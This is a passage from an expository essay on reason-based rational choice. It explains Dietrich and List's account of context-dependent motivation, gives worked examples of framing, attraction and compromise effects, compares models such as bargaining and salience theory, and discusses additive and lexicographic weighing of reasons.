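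When there is no chocolate, Coco sees every fruit as the empty bundle ∅, since he doesn't care about any of the fruit's properties. Dietrich and List have to specify that he ranks this bundle equal to itself. Otherwise no fruit would count as at least as good as the others, and he would choose nothing instead of being happy with any of them.

Suppose the basket contains two small apples and one big banana. Pauline sees each apple as {small, polite}, because taking one would leave the other. She sees the banana as {big}, because it is the only banana. She ranks {small, polite} above {big}, so she takes an apple. William cares about the same properties when there is no chocolate, so he also takes an apple.

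Now someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear. Pauline still sees the apples as {small, polite} and the banana as {big}. She sees the pear as {small}, because it is the only pear. She takes an apple again. But William stops caring about politeness. He sees the apples and the pear as {small} and the banana as {big}, so he takes the banana.

Bonnie takes the banana from both baskets. Coco is happy with any of the three fruits in the first basket but takes the banana from the second.

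No fixed ranking of the fruits fits William's choices. He takes the banana when all four fruits are available, so a ranking would have to put it at least as high as both apples. But then he should also be willing to take it when the pear is missing, and he isn't. His choices have the same form as those of the diner who switched from apple pie to brownies on hearing about the crème caramel. William doesn't take the pear, just as the diner didn't take the crème caramel, but in his case there is an explanation for why the pear's presence matters.

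No ranking fits all of Pauline's choices either, although these two baskets don't show it. If the basket has only one small apple and one big banana, each fruit is the last of its kind, so Pauline sees them as {small} and {big} and takes the banana. If someone adds a second small apple, she sees both apples as {small, polite} and takes one of them. She cares about the same properties in both baskets, but the first apple has gained one of those properties. William, by contrast, changed his mind because he had stopped caring about a property that the apples still had.

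### Two ways in which the context can matter

Dietrich and List distinguish two kinds of context-dependence. An agent's motivation is context-variant if M is not constant, meaning she cares about different properties in different contexts. It is context-related if, in at least one context, she cares about a relational property or a context property. Each kind can occur without the other, which gives four combinations.

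| | Cares about the same properties in every context | Cares about different properties in different contexts |
|---|---|---|
| **Cares only about option properties** | Bonnie: x_K = P(x) ∩ M | Coco: x_K = P(x) ∩ M(K) |
| **Also cares about relational or context properties** | Pauline: x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M | William: x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K) |

The general formula for an option x as perceived in context K is P(x, K) ∩ M(K). In Bonnie's case, K drops out of both terms because she sees a big banana the same way whatever else is in the basket. This leaves P(x) ∩ M, where P(x) is the bundle of x's option properties. Hers is the only one of the four cases that fits the classical theory.

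A context property can therefore influence a choice in two ways. In Coco's and William's cases, the presence of chocolate changes what they care about, but it isn't one of the things they care about. In other cases, the agent cares about the context property itself.

The professor who votes for a reform only if the dean and president have followed the proper procedures is probably an example of the second kind. A reasons structure for her needs just two properties: "reform", which the option of voting for the reform has, and "breach", which holds in any context where the dean and president broke the rules. She cares about both properties in every context, and her ranking includes

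{reform} > ∅ and {breach} > {reform, breach}.

If there has been no breach, the voter sees the reform as {reform} and the status quo as ∅, and she votes for the reform. If there has been a breach, she sees them as {reform, breach} and {breach}, and she votes against the reform. Since both options share the breach, it affects her vote only by changing how she values the reform.

Economists had already modelled each kind of context-dependence separately. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein in 2008, and Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel in 2009, described a context as the available options plus another factor that affects choice but shouldn't, such as the wording of a question. Dietrich and List interpret these as models of context-variance.

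Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura's 2009 model concerns context-relatedness. The agent sets aside any option that violates a norm, such as a rule against taking the last apple, and takes the one she prefers from the rest. The model gives a reason for avoiding the last apple, but no reason for her choice among the remaining fruit beyond her preference. Neither kind of model fully describes William, who follows a norm in some contexts and forgets it in others.

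It can be hard to tell which kind of context-dependence a person has, because a modeller can always rewrite a context-variant explanation as a context-invariant one that predicts the same choices in the contexts observed so far. For example, Coco might care about size only when he smells chocolate. Or he might always care about both size and chocolate, but rank big fruit above small only in bundles that include chocolate. The first description seems more natural, but his choices from the baskets fit both.

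### Which kinds of context-dependence are irrational?

Dietrich and List suggest that bounded rationality often involves context-variance, and that sophisticated rationality often involves context-relatedness. Their abstract pairs bounded rationality with framing effects and sophisticated rationality with social norms. William and Pauline fit this pattern. William is trying to be polite and gets distracted, whereas Pauline has a consistent concern that involves the other fruit in the basket. But Dietrich and List say they don't claim the pattern always holds, and there are counterexamples to both halves.

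Context-variance, in which a person's concerns change with the context, can be rational. Suppose a man chooses moisturiser over sunscreen on a cloudy day and sunscreen over moisturiser on a sunny one. A natural explanation is that he cares about protection from ultraviolet light only when the sun is out. Dietrich and List use a similar example to make the technical point that his choice on the cloudy day is no evidence about what he cares about on the sunny one.

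One could object that this man's concerns never change. Perhaps he always wants to avoid sunburn, and sunscreen helps with that only when it's sunny. On this description, he cares about a relational property in every context, so his motivation is context-related rather than context-variant. This may well describe most people who buy sunscreen better. But someone else might not think about ultraviolet light on cloudy days, and he would be no less rational than the first man.

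Moral theories can be context-variant too. *What matters and how it matters*, Dietrich and List's later paper on representing moral theories, lets the morally relevant properties differ between contexts, so it can include relativist theories. A theory can vary with context in this way without anyone being distracted.

Some philosophers go further and defend framing effects themselves. In *Against extensionality* (2022), José Luis Bermúdez argues that some, but not all, framing effects are rational. His argument relies on what he calls quasi-cyclical preferences, in which someone prefers A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same outcome under different descriptions. For instance, a manager might prefer keeping a promise to losing a client, and prefer losing the client to sacking a friend, even though she knows the promise was to sack that friend.

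Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. On this view, the manager likes one aspect of sacking her friend and dislikes another, and faces an ordinary trade-off between them.

In Dietrich and List's terms, the disagreement depends on what the manager has in mind when she decides. If she thinks about both the promise and the friendship, both properties are in M(K) however someone describes the situation to her. Her motivation is then context-invariant, and she just faces a hard choice. If she thinks about the promise only when someone mentions it, her motivation is context-variant, but she is harder to call rational, because she is ignoring something she knows matters to her. Cases like hers are therefore weaker counterexamples than the sunscreen case.

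Context-relatedness doesn't have to be sophisticated. Dietrich and List mention a shopper whose rule of thumb is to buy a banana of above-average size for the batch, which they classify as bounded rationality. Being above average is a relational property. Suppose she will accept any above-average banana. If the bananas are 12, 18 and 21 centimetres long, the average is 17, so she will take either of the longer two. If the shop sells the 12-centimetre banana, the average rises to 19.5, and she will no longer accept the 18-centimetre one.

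No fixed ranking of the bananas fits these choices, for the same reason that none fits the polite guest's. A modeller can explain them by assuming that the shopper always cares only about whether a banana is above average, with {above average} > ∅. This reasons structure is context-related and context-invariant, like Pauline's, even though the shopper is using a crude shortcut and Pauline is being considerate.

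The attraction effect may be another example. People who choose a beer because it is better than another on the list are responding to a relational property, one that depends on what else is available. Their choice doesn't seem more sophisticated than that of people who consider only the beer's price and quality.

These counterexamples matter because of how Dietrich and List explain the classical theory's failure to separate bounded from sophisticated rationality. They say the theory lacks an account of how agents perceive their options. Their framework supplies one, and it reveals differences that a list of choices would hide. But William and the man who buys sunscreen only for sunny days have reasons structures of a similar form. In both cases, a context property determines whether the agent cares about something else.

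Sunshine makes protection from ultraviolet light more useful, whereas the smell of chocolate doesn't make politeness less important. That is a judgement about normative reasons, and it can't be derived from a theory of what motivates people.

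## Explaining framing, attraction and compromise effects

Dietrich and List invented their four fruit-eaters, but they meant the framework to cover real people too. They apply it to framing effects, reference points, and the attraction and compromise effects. For each, they offer a context-related explanation and a context-variant one, in which the agent cares only about option properties. The two explanations predict the same choices but describe quite different people.

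A reasons structure describes one person, but most of the experiments compare percentages across groups. When adding a worse pen made the Cross pen more popular, most people probably chose what they would have chosen anyway. The derivations below show how an effect could occur in one person, but not how many people it affects.

### Framing and reference points

A framing effect is a kind of choice reversal. The agent chooses one option over another in context K and makes the opposite choice in context K′, and in at least one of the two contexts she isn't indifferent.

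In the disease problem, the two contexts have the same options but different wordings. Call the certain programme A and the gamble B. A modeller can give each programme two properties that describe the same fact, like "80% fat-free" and "20% fat". A has "200 saved for certain" and "400 dead for certain". B has "perhaps all saved" and "perhaps nobody dead". The context-variant explanation is that the wording determines which of these properties the agent cares about:

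- If the question is about lives saved, M(K) = {200 saved for certain, perhaps all saved}.
- If the question is about deaths, M(K′) = {400 dead for certain, perhaps nobody dead}.

Her ranking of bundles is the same in both contexts and includes {200 saved for certain} > {perhaps all saved} and {perhaps nobody dead} > {400 dead for certain}. She therefore chooses A under the first wording and B under the second.

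In the context-related explanation, she cares about the same three properties in both contexts: "certain", "risky" and "worded in deaths". She ranks {certain} above {risky}, but {risky, worded in deaths} above {certain, worded in deaths}. This predicts the same choices, but it implies that she has a policy of gambling whenever a question mentions deaths, and it's hard to believe that anyone does.

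Dietrich and List suggest using the term "framing effect" only for reversals that come from context-variance, because people usually think of framing effects as irrational or unconscious. The polite guest's reversal is then not a framing effect, which seems right. The drawback is that identifying a framing effect requires a view about what the agent cares about, in addition to observing their choices.

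Reference-dependent choice works in a similar way. Dietrich and List consider an agent who always takes the available option closest to some reference point, such as a default. Suppose an employee can pay 3%, 6% or 12% of her salary into a pension. If the form lists 5% as the standard rate, she picks 6%, which is one point away. If it lists 10%, she picks 12%, which is two points away.

Perhaps she cares about being close to the standard rate, whatever it is. This is a relational property, and she cares about it in both contexts. She might reasonably treat the standard rate as expert advice. Alternatively, the first form may make her care about being close to 5% and the second about being close to 10%, without her caring that these rates are standard. Closeness to a fixed number is an option property, so in this explanation her motivation is context-variant. Dietrich and List describe the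 first explanation as sophisticated and the second as less than rational, and they say that which one is correct depends on her psychology.

### The attraction effect

Suppose each option has a score on two dimensions, and higher is better. The options are x = (8, 3), y = (3, 8) and a decoy d = (7, 2). x dominates d, but y does not, because d scores higher than y on the first dimension.

Dietrich and List simplify the attraction effect to a tendency to choose whichever option dominates the most others. In the context-related explanation, the agent cares about properties of the form P_k, "dominates exactly k of the available options", and prefers options with a higher k. The table shows how she sees the options in each context.

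| Available | x | y | d | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | {P₀} | {P₀} | | x and y |
| {y, d} | | {P₀} | {P₀} | y and d |
| {x, d} | {P₁} | | {P₀} | x |
| {x, y, d} | {P₁} | {P₀} | {P₀} | x |

No fixed ranking of the options fits these choices. She is willing to choose y when x is available and when d is available, so y V x and y V d. She also chooses y when y itself is available, so y V y. Revelation Coherence then requires y to be among the options she chooses from {x, y, d}, but she chooses only x.

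In the context-variant explanation, the agent cares about the property D_z, "dominates z", only when z is available. She ranks bundles by how many of these properties they contain. When only x and y are available, she cares about D_x and D_y. Neither option has either property, so she sees both as the empty bundle ∅ and is indifferent. Option x already dominates d, but she starts to care about D_d only when d becomes available. She then sees x as {D_d} and both y and d as ∅, so she chooses x.

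The tie between y and d looks odd, since y's scores add up to 11 and d's only to 9. The result doesn't depend on the tie, because y V d would still hold if she always chose y over d. But the tie shows how crude this reasons structure is. An agent who cares only about dominance would be indifferent between (8, 3) and (7, 100), because neither dominates the other. To describe a real shopper, the modeller would have to include the scores among the properties and decide how much weight to give dominance relative to them.

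### The compromise effect

For the compromise effect, let a = (1, 9), b = (5, 5) and c = (9, 1). No option dominates another, so an agent who counted dominated rivals would be indifferent among all three. Dietrich and List therefore use a different property, simplifying the compromise effect to a tendency to choose the option that avoids being worst on as many dimensions as possible.

In the context-related explanation, the agent always cares about two relational properties, P₁ ("beats at least one available option on the first dimension") and P₂ (the same for the second dimension), and prefers options that have more of them. In any pair, each option beats the other on one dimension, so she is indifferent. When all three are available, she sees a as {P₂}, c as {P₁} and b as {P₁, P₂}, so she chooses b. This also violates Revelation Coherence, since she is willing to choose a when the only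 alternative is b or the only alternative is c, but not when both are available.

In the context-variant explanation, the agent cares about option properties such as "beats a on the first dimension", but only for rivals that are available. She counts the dimensions on which an option beats at least one available rival. With all three options available, b beats a on the first dimension and c on the second, while a and c each beat a rival on only one dimension.

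The rule for the compromise effect also produces the attraction effect. In {x, y, d}, y is worst on the first dimension and d is worst on the second, so the agent chooses x, which is worst on neither. An agent who only wants to avoid options that are worst on some dimension could therefore show both effects.

However, if (4, 4) is added to a, b and c, the rule makes the agent equally happy with (4, 4) and (5, 5), because neither is worst on either dimension. Few people would knowingly choose an option that is worse on both dimensions.

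### Bargaining between two criteria

In *Reason-based choice: A bargaining rationale for the attraction and compromise effects*, Geoffroy de Clippel and Kfir Eliaz (2012) avoid this flaw with a single rule that produces both effects. They treat a hard choice as a negotiation between two inner selves, each of which ranks the options by a different criterion. An option's score on a criterion is the number of available options that are worse by that criterion. Each option therefore has two scores, and the agent chooses the option whose lower score is highest.

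| Option | Score on first criterion | Score on second criterion | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = (8, 3) | 2 | 1 | **1** |
| y = (3, 8) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| d = (7, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a = (1, 9) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| b = (5, 5) | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| c = (9, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses x from the first three options and b from the last three. Adding (4, 4) to a, b and c raises b's lower score to 2, while the new option's lower score is 1, so she chooses b.

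The same rule is more naturally described as a procedure. Each self names its favourite option. If they disagree, each names its top two, then its top three, and so on until some option is on both lists.

The rule depends on the selves compromising. If the agent added the two scores instead, she would still choose x over y and d, because their totals would be 3, 2 and 1. But a, b and c would each total 2, so there would be no compromise effect.

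De Clippel and Eliaz also worked out how an observer could test the model without knowing the two criteria. If someone takes only x from {x, y}, the model implies that x is better by both criteria, so she should never take y from any set that includes x. An added option can therefore break a tie but can't overturn a definite preference. Attraction experiments rarely test this, because most show different sets to different people.

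Another test involves four options. Suppose someone is indifferent between any two of a, b and c but chooses b when all three are available, making b her compromise. If she chooses only w when a fourth option, w, is added, she must also choose only w from {b, w}. Dietrich and List's framework implies neither of these restrictions, because it lets an agent's ranking of two options reverse between contexts.

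The bargaining model uses only the order of the options on each criterion. If the decoy were (4, 0) instead of (7, 2), every score in the table would be the same. Dietrich and List's two rules also use only this order.

### When the size of the difference matters

In their earlier paper *Context-Dependent Preferences*, Tversky and Simonson (1993) did let the size of the differences matter. They gave each option a value with two parts. One part is a weighted sum of the option's features, with weights that depend on the background context, such as options the person encountered earlier. The other part comes from comparing the option with each of the other options on offer.

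In a simplified version of the second part, an option gains one point for each unit by which it beats a rival and loses two points for each unit by which it falls short, added up over all its rivals. In the first set, x scores −3, y −7 and d −12. In the second set, b scores −8, and a and c each score −12. Counting losses double therefore produces both effects, because the middle option has no large losses and the decoy gives x a rival that it beats on everything. With a decoy at (4, 0), x would still win, but its lead over y would fall from 4 points to 1.

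The background weights also allow the same set of options to lead to different choices depending on what the person saw beforehand, a prediction the bargaining model does not make.

A later model, in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019), replaces loss aversion with ratios. If x_n is option x's score on dimension n, then the value of x in the set X is

V(x; X) = Σ_n Σ_{y≠x} x_n / (x_n + y_n), where y ranges over the other options in X.

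With our first set, x gets 2.13 and y gets 2.10, although they tie when d is absent. With the second set, b wins, but it also beats a by 1.19 to 0.81 when they are the only two options. The model therefore predicts that people lean towards balanced options even without a third option that puts them in the middle. To support pairwise comparison, the paper cites eye-tracking research, including a 2014 study by Noguchi and Stewart, which found that people typically compare options two at a time on one dimension. This finding also supports the context-variant explanation of the compromise effect, in which the agent cares about properties such as "beats a on the first dimension".

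Salience theory is about attention to features rather than losses. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, consider a shopper choosing between an Australian wine that costs $10 and a French one that costs $20. She values their quality at $20 and $30, so without any distortion the two wines are equally good value. But she gives extra weight to whichever feature of a wine stands out more from the average of the set. One measure of how much a feature stands out is

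|feature − average| / (feature + average).

In the shop, the average price is $15 and the average quality is $25. The French wine gets 5/35 for price and 5/55 for quality, so its price stands out. The same is true of the Australian wine. If quality q stands out, the wine's value to the shopper is

2q/(1 + δ) − 2δp/(1 + δ),

where p is the price and δ, which is between 0 and 1, is lower for people whose attention distorts their choices more. If price stands out, the two weights swap places. The table gives the values when δ = 0.5.

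| Where she chooses | French | Australian | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | −6.7 | 0 | Australian |
| Shop, with a $30 wine of quality 30 added | 26.7 | 0 | French |
| Restaurant, which charges $40 more for each | 0 | −6.7 | French |

The $30 wine is a decoy because it costs more than the French wine and is no better. It raises the average price to $20, the price of the French wine, so the French wine stands out for its quality but no longer for its price.

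The restaurant has no decoy. The French wine still costs $10 more, but a $10 difference is less noticeable at those prices. The bargaining model can't explain this switch, because the wines rank the same on both criteria as they did in the shop. Dietrich and List's rules don't predict it either. In a version that includes expected prices, Bordalo and colleagues also predict that an unexpected price rise has the opposite effect, drawing attention to price and making people buy cheaper goods, as drivers do when they switch to a lower grade of petrol.

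Bordalo and colleagues predict that decoys generally help expensive, high-quality goods and not cheap ones. They cite a 1995 survey of experiments by Heath and Chatterjee that found this asymmetry. In Simonson's beer experiment, however, a decoy made the cheaper beer more popular, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction. A survey is better evidence than one experiment, but the prediction is probably too strong as a general rule.

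Salience theory resembles context-variance, since a feature can matter more in one context than in another. As δ approaches 0, the shopper comes to ignore the less noticeable feature. But in Dietrich and List's framework, the agent looks for the same properties in every option she is comparing, while in the decoy example, quality stands out for the French wine and price for the Australian one. More importantly, Bordalo and colleagues have a formula for what stands out, whereas Dietrich and List leave the modeller to work out M from the agent's choices and whatever else is known about her.

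Some economists doubt that we need any of this theory to explain the compromise effect. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* describes a proposal by Wernerfelt, Prelec and Zettelmeyer that the effect results from rational inference. Someone who doesn't know how good a camera he needs may still know that his needs are about average, so he reasonably picks the middle one. But inference can't be the whole explanation, since Simonson and Tversky found the effect among people who had already looked at all the cameras.

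### Frames, norms and multiple rankings

Other models separate the options from everything else in the context. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, use "frame" to mean a factor that affects a choice but shouldn't, such as a default, the order of a list or the number of advertisements for each product. For example, someone might keep the default unless another option is better by more than a certain margin.

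Salant and Rubinstein pay special attention to people for whom each frame brings a particular ranking to mind. Such a person can choose differently when the wording or the default changes, but her choices within any one frame must fit a single ranking. The model therefore covers framing effects and some kinds of reference dependence, but it rules out the attraction effect when the only change is an added decoy.

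A different kind of agent in their paper can violate the classical conditions within a single frame. Suppose a shopper prefers z to y and y to x, but only has time to consider the first two items on a list. From the list x, y, z, she considers x and y, and takes y. If x is out of stock, she considers y and z, and takes z. She reverses her choice between y and z because she didn't consider z the first time, not because she cares about dominance, manners or the middle position.

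Bossert and Suzumura's model, in which the agent first sets aside options that violate a norm, can produce a compromise effect. Suppose a restaurant guest wants the best wine but thinks it rude to order the most expensive. She orders the cheap wine if the menu has only a cheap and a medium-priced one, but the medium-priced wine if the menu also has an expensive one. Adding an even cheaper wine would never push her towards a lower price, so a norm like this produces a compromise effect in one direction only, unless she also thinks it rude to look stingy. Simonson found that people expect less criticism for choosing a middle option, which suggests that such norms may play some part.

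The most permissive of these models is in Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. The agent has several rankings, and her choice from each set is the best option according to one of them. The wine buyer, for instance, might have one ranking with the Australian wine first and another with the French wine first. She uses the first ranking in the shop and the second when the decoy is there.

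This model doesn't determine which ranking the agent uses when, so with enough rankings it fits any choices. The modeller only needs one ranking for each option, with that option at the top, and can assume that the agent uses it whenever she chooses that option. Kalai and colleagues therefore calculate the minimum number of rankings needed to explain several ways of choosing. The model only makes predictions if the modeller limits the number of rankings. In Dietrich and List's framework, by contrast, a single ranking of bundles generates all the agent's rankings of options, so what she does in one context can be evidence about what she will do in another.

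### Does the reason-based account explain the effects?

Dietrich and List say their applications show that the framework can "accommodate" these behaviours, and that is the right word for the derivations taken alone. They define the attraction effect as a tendency to choose the option that dominates the most others, and then attribute to the agent a preference for dominating more options, so the effect follows only because they assumed it.

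A reasons structure explains more if it also makes predictions about cases that the modeller didn't use to construct it, as the structure for the attraction effect does. Suppose we add two decoys that only x dominates, (7, 2) and (6, 1), and one that only y dominates, (2, 7). This structure predicts that the agent will choose x, because x dominates two options and y dominates only one. The structure for the compromise effect predicts that she will be indifferent between x, y and (7, 2), because none of them is worst on either dimension. An experiment with these five options could help to show which structure is closer to the truth.

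Some existing results conflict with the derivations. In one of Simonson's experiments, a flat became more popular when the list included another flat that nobody could choose. Dietrich and List's properties are defined by comparing an option only with the available ones, so they predict no change. A modeller could redefine the properties to include every flat on the list, but would be doing so after seeing the result.

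According to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, context has less effect on how much people say they would pay than on what they choose. This makes sense if a decoy mainly gives people a reason to take one option over another, because someone pricing a single item doesn't need such a reason. Another possible explanation is that people naming a price also compare the item with products outside the set, which would weaken the decoy's effect.

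An explanation is also better if there is independent evidence that the agent cares about the properties it relies on. Simonson's justification and think-aloud experiments provide such evidence for the attraction effect, and it favours the context-related explanation, at least for people who consciously use the comparison as an argument. His evidence on the compromise effect is harder to interpret, because people may pick the middle option to avoid criticism.

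The framing derivation is the weakest of the four. A question about deaths plausibly makes people think about deaths, but the modeller also has to make two separate assumptions about how people rank bundles: that they prefer a certain rescue to a possible one, and that they prefer a possible escape from death to certain deaths. The main evidence for both assumptions is the choices themselves. Tversky and Kahneman derive both preferences from a general pattern in how people treat gains and losses, which can also be used to predict choices between other gambles.

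## How reasons are weighed together

A reasons structure ranks whole bundles of properties, but people usually talk about the weight of single reasons. A student looking for a flat might say that rent matters more to her than distance, or that noise hardly matters at all. Whether a ranking of bundles can support such claims depends on how the properties in a bundle combine.

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, studied this ranking in a theory of preferences that preceded their theory of choice contexts. At any time, the agent has a set M of motivating reasons. Dietrich and List treat reasons as propositions that are true of some options and false of others, though they say they could equally have called them properties. They call the ranking of combinations of reasons a weighing relation. It has the same role as the fundamental preference relation in their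 later theory, so ≥ can stand for both.

### A fixed ranking and changing reasons

Write ≿_M for the agent's preferences over options when M is her set of motivating reasons. For each M, these preferences are complete and transitive. The theory has two axioms about how they depend on M:

- **Axiom 1.** If the same motivating reasons are true of two options, the agent is indifferent between them.
- **Axiom 2.** If more reasons become motivating, but none of the new ones is true of x or of y, the agent's preference between x and y stays the same.

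Suppose that whenever M and M′ are possible sets of motivating reasons, the set of reasons they share, M ∩ M′, is possible too. Dietrich and List prove that an agent then satisfies both axioms if and only if there is a single weighing relation ≥ such that, for every possible M and all options x and y,

x ≿_M y if and only if {R ∈ M : R is true of x} ≥ {R ∈ M : R is true of y}.

The main task in the proof is to show that the agent always ranks two combinations S and T the same way. If she sees x as S and y as T when her reasons are M, and x′ as S and y′ as T when her reasons are M′, the proof must show that she ranks x relative to y under M the same way she ranks x′ relative to y′ under M′.

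1. Every reason in S or T belongs to both M and M′, so it belongs to M ∩ M′.
2. The remaining reasons in M are therefore true of neither x nor y. By Axiom 2, she ranks x and y the same way under M as under M ∩ M′. Likewise, she ranks x′ and y′ the same way under M′ as under M ∩ M′.
3. Under M ∩ M′, she sees x and x′ as S, and y and y′ as T. By Axiom 1 she is indifferent within each pair, so she must rank x against y as she ranks x′ against y′.

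Dietrich and List give the example of someone comparing health-care systems. Her two possible reasons are that everyone has access (A) and that care is cheap for her (C). Her weighing relation is {A, C} > {A} > {C} > ∅. The table compares a universal system that is expensive for her with a cheap one that leaves some people out.

| Motivating reasons | Universal system | Cheap system | Preferred |
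|---|---|---|---|
| C | ∅ | {C} | Cheap |
| A | {A} | ∅ | Universal |
| A and C | {A} | {C} | Universal |

If she cares only about cost at first and then starts to care about access as well, she switches from the cheap system to the universal one, even if she learns nothing new about either. In the classical theory, new information can change an agent's preferences between uncertain prospects, but not her preferences between fully described outcomes. Dietrich and List think those can change too, as when a businessman survives a plane crash and comes to prefer a life of charity to a life of making money.

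How plausible the axioms are depends on what makes a reason motivating. If people are motivated by the reasons they attend to, Axiom 1 is close to trivial, because someone who ignores every difference between two options has no basis for preferring either. Dietrich and List also consider the view that a reason motivates people only when they understand it qualitatively. On this view, Axiom 1 implies that a policy maker who lacks a qualitative understanding of war is indifferent between two policies that differ only in that one leads to war. This is hard to believe, since even abstract knowledge of war should be enough to give the policy maker a preference.

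Axiom 2 has an apparent counterexample. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. Once he starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, his attitude to food also becomes more refined and he prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves alcohol. Dietrich and List reply that the sophistication of the food must have become a second motivating reason at the same time. That is a natural reading, but if a modeller can always add an unnoticed reason, no change of preference could refute the axiom.

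The axioms also allow some strange weighing relations. Suppose the only cars on the market are a Hummer, which is fast and big, a Beetle, which is fast and green, and a hybrid, which is big and green. A buyer's preferences depend on which two properties she cares about:

- If she cares about speed and size, she ranks the Hummer first, the Beetle second and the hybrid third, so {fast} > {big}.
- If she cares about size and the environment, she ranks the hybrid first, the Hummer second and the Beetle third, so {big} > {green}.
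- If she cares about speed and the environment, she ranks the Beetle first, the hybrid second and the Hummer third, so {green} > {fast}.

Each of these preference orders is transitive, but the weighing relation behind them goes in a circle, so no property weighs most with her. The circle would be impossible if the market also had a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only green, because she would have to rank those cars in a single transitive order when she cared about all three properties. Dietrich and List prove that a complete and transitive weighing relation exists if, for every possible combination of reasons, some option has exactly that combination. The proof also requires a mild assumption about which sets of reasons are possible.

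### Adding up weights

In additive weighing, each reason R has a number w(R), positive if it counts in favour of an option and negative if it counts against. The agent compares the sums:

S ≥ T if and only if Σ_{R∈S} w(R) ≥ Σ_{R∈T} w(R).

In the health-care example, weights of 2 for access and 1 for cost give the right ranking, because 3 > 2 > 1 > 0. Weights of 100 and 1 give the same ranking, so the ranking shows that access outweighs cost for her, but not by how much.

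A ranking can be additive only if it is separable, meaning that adding the same reasons to both sides of a comparison never changes the result. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2013) shows what separability requires of preferences by replacing Axiom 2 with a stronger axiom. Under this axiom, an agent's preference between x and y doesn't change when the agent becomes motivated by new reasons, provided each new reason is true of both options or of neither. Dietrich and List don't defend the axiom in general, because it rules out reasons that affect each other's force.

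Separability does not quite guarantee that a ranking can be represented by additive weights. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a separable ranking of the combinations of five items that no set of weights reproduces. But most people need only separability when they talk about reasons for and against. Dietrich and List point out that a reason unambiguously counts for or against the options it is true of only in the separable case. Otherwise, whether it counts for or against them can depend on which other reasons are present.

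Adding weights also creates a risk of double counting. Someone who recommends a film because it is funny, and also because it will make you laugh, has arguably given you only one reason. Faroldi's *The Structure of Reasons* (2025) proposes reason structuralism, a theory that aims to explain how reasons aggregate and when someone has counted one twice. The theory also covers partial reasons and the subtraction of one reason from another. In Dietrich and List's framework, the modeller has to prevent double counting by choosing the properties carefully or by using a ranking that isn't additive.

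### Letting the most important difference decide

In lexicographic weighing, the agent ranks the properties by importance and compares two options on the most important property. If only one option has it, she prefers that option. If both or neither have it, she moves on to the next property.

Suppose the student wants a flat to be close to campus, cheap and quiet, in that order of importance. She prefers a flat that is close but neither cheap nor quiet to one that is cheap and quiet but not close, because she compares them on closeness first and they differ there. Polite Pauline also weighs lexicographically, since she prefers any fruit she can take politely to any she can't, and considers size only to break ties.

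Michael Mandler, Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti modelled shoppers who use a checklist in this way. The shopper takes the first property on her list and discards every option without it, unless that would leave her with nothing. She then does the same with the next property. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues studied a similar rule, take-the-best, which is mainly for judging facts. To guess which of two cities is larger, for example, you check one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stop at the first one that distinguishes them.

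With a fixed, finite list of yes-or-no properties, lexicographic weighing is a special case of adding up weights. If the student's three properties have weights of 4, 2 and 1, each weight is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones, so the sums always agree with the lexicographic order. An observer therefore can't tell from her choices among flats whether she adds up weights or stops at the first difference. The observer could instead look at what information she checks, or add another attraction, such as a balcony, to the cheap, quiet flat. If she adds up weights and a balcony has a weight of 2, that flat now beats the close one by 5 to 4. If she stops at the first difference, she will still choose the close one, however many less important attractions the other flat has.

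Dick de Jongh and Fenrong Liu proposed a lexicographic theory of preferences in 2009. Dietrich and List point out that in this theory, preferences change only if the order of importance changes. In Dietrich and List's own theory, that order can stay fixed while the properties the agent considers change. If the student stops thinking about distance, she will prefer the cheap flat, even though distance would still come first if she thought about it. Horty's theory also gives reasons an order of priority, but it orders rules that connect facts to conclusions.

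### Reasons that change each other's force

In a well-known example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but together they are a reason to run, because the rain cools you down. Suppose a jogger is indifferent between running and staying in when the weather is mild and dry. She stays in if it is only hot or only raining, but runs if it is hot and raining.

No additive weights fit this pattern. Weights here are relative to staying in, which therefore has a weight of 0. Let r be the weight of running, h the weight of running in the heat, and p the weight of running in the rain.

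1. In mild, dry weather she is indifferent, so r = 0.
2. When it is only hot she stays in, so r + h < 0, and therefore h < 0.
3. When it is only raining she stays in, so r + p < 0, and therefore p < 0.
4. When it is hot and raining she runs, so r + h + p > 0, and therefore h + p > 0. But h and p are both negative, so this is impossible.

The proof also works if she prefers to run in mild, dry weather, but it fails if she prefers to stay in. With r = −3, h = 2 and p = 2, the totals are −1 when it is only hot, −1 when it is only raining and 1 when it is both, which fits what she does on those days. But heat and rain then each count in favour of running, though neither is enough by itself to make her run. An observer who never sees her in mild, dry weather can't tell whether she is this jogger or the one who prefers to run on such days.

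A ranking of bundles has no trouble with the original jogger:

{run, hot, rainy} > {run} ≡ ∅ > {run, hot} ≡ {run, rainy}.

A modeller can keep the weights additive by counting "hot and rainy together" as a further property. If heat and rain each have a weight of −1 and the new property has a weight of 3, running when it is both hot and rainy has a total weight of 1. The same method works for any ranking of finitely many bundles that is complete and transitive. However, ten properties might then need 1,023 weights, one for each combination. Additive weighing is therefore a substantive claim only if something limits which combinations count as properties.

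Additive weights also fail to represent the preferences of the professor who prefers a reform to the status quo unless the dean and president have broken the rules, in which case she prefers the status quo. The breach is a context property, so with additive weights it adds the same amount to both options and can't change which one she prefers. In any separable ranking, a context property can't change the agent's choice unless it also changes which other properties she cares about.

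The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends holism, the view that a consideration can be a reason for something in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. Dietrich and List note that philosophers often call the denial of separability holism and its acceptance atomism. These labels usually apply to normative reasons, but motivating reasons can work the same way.

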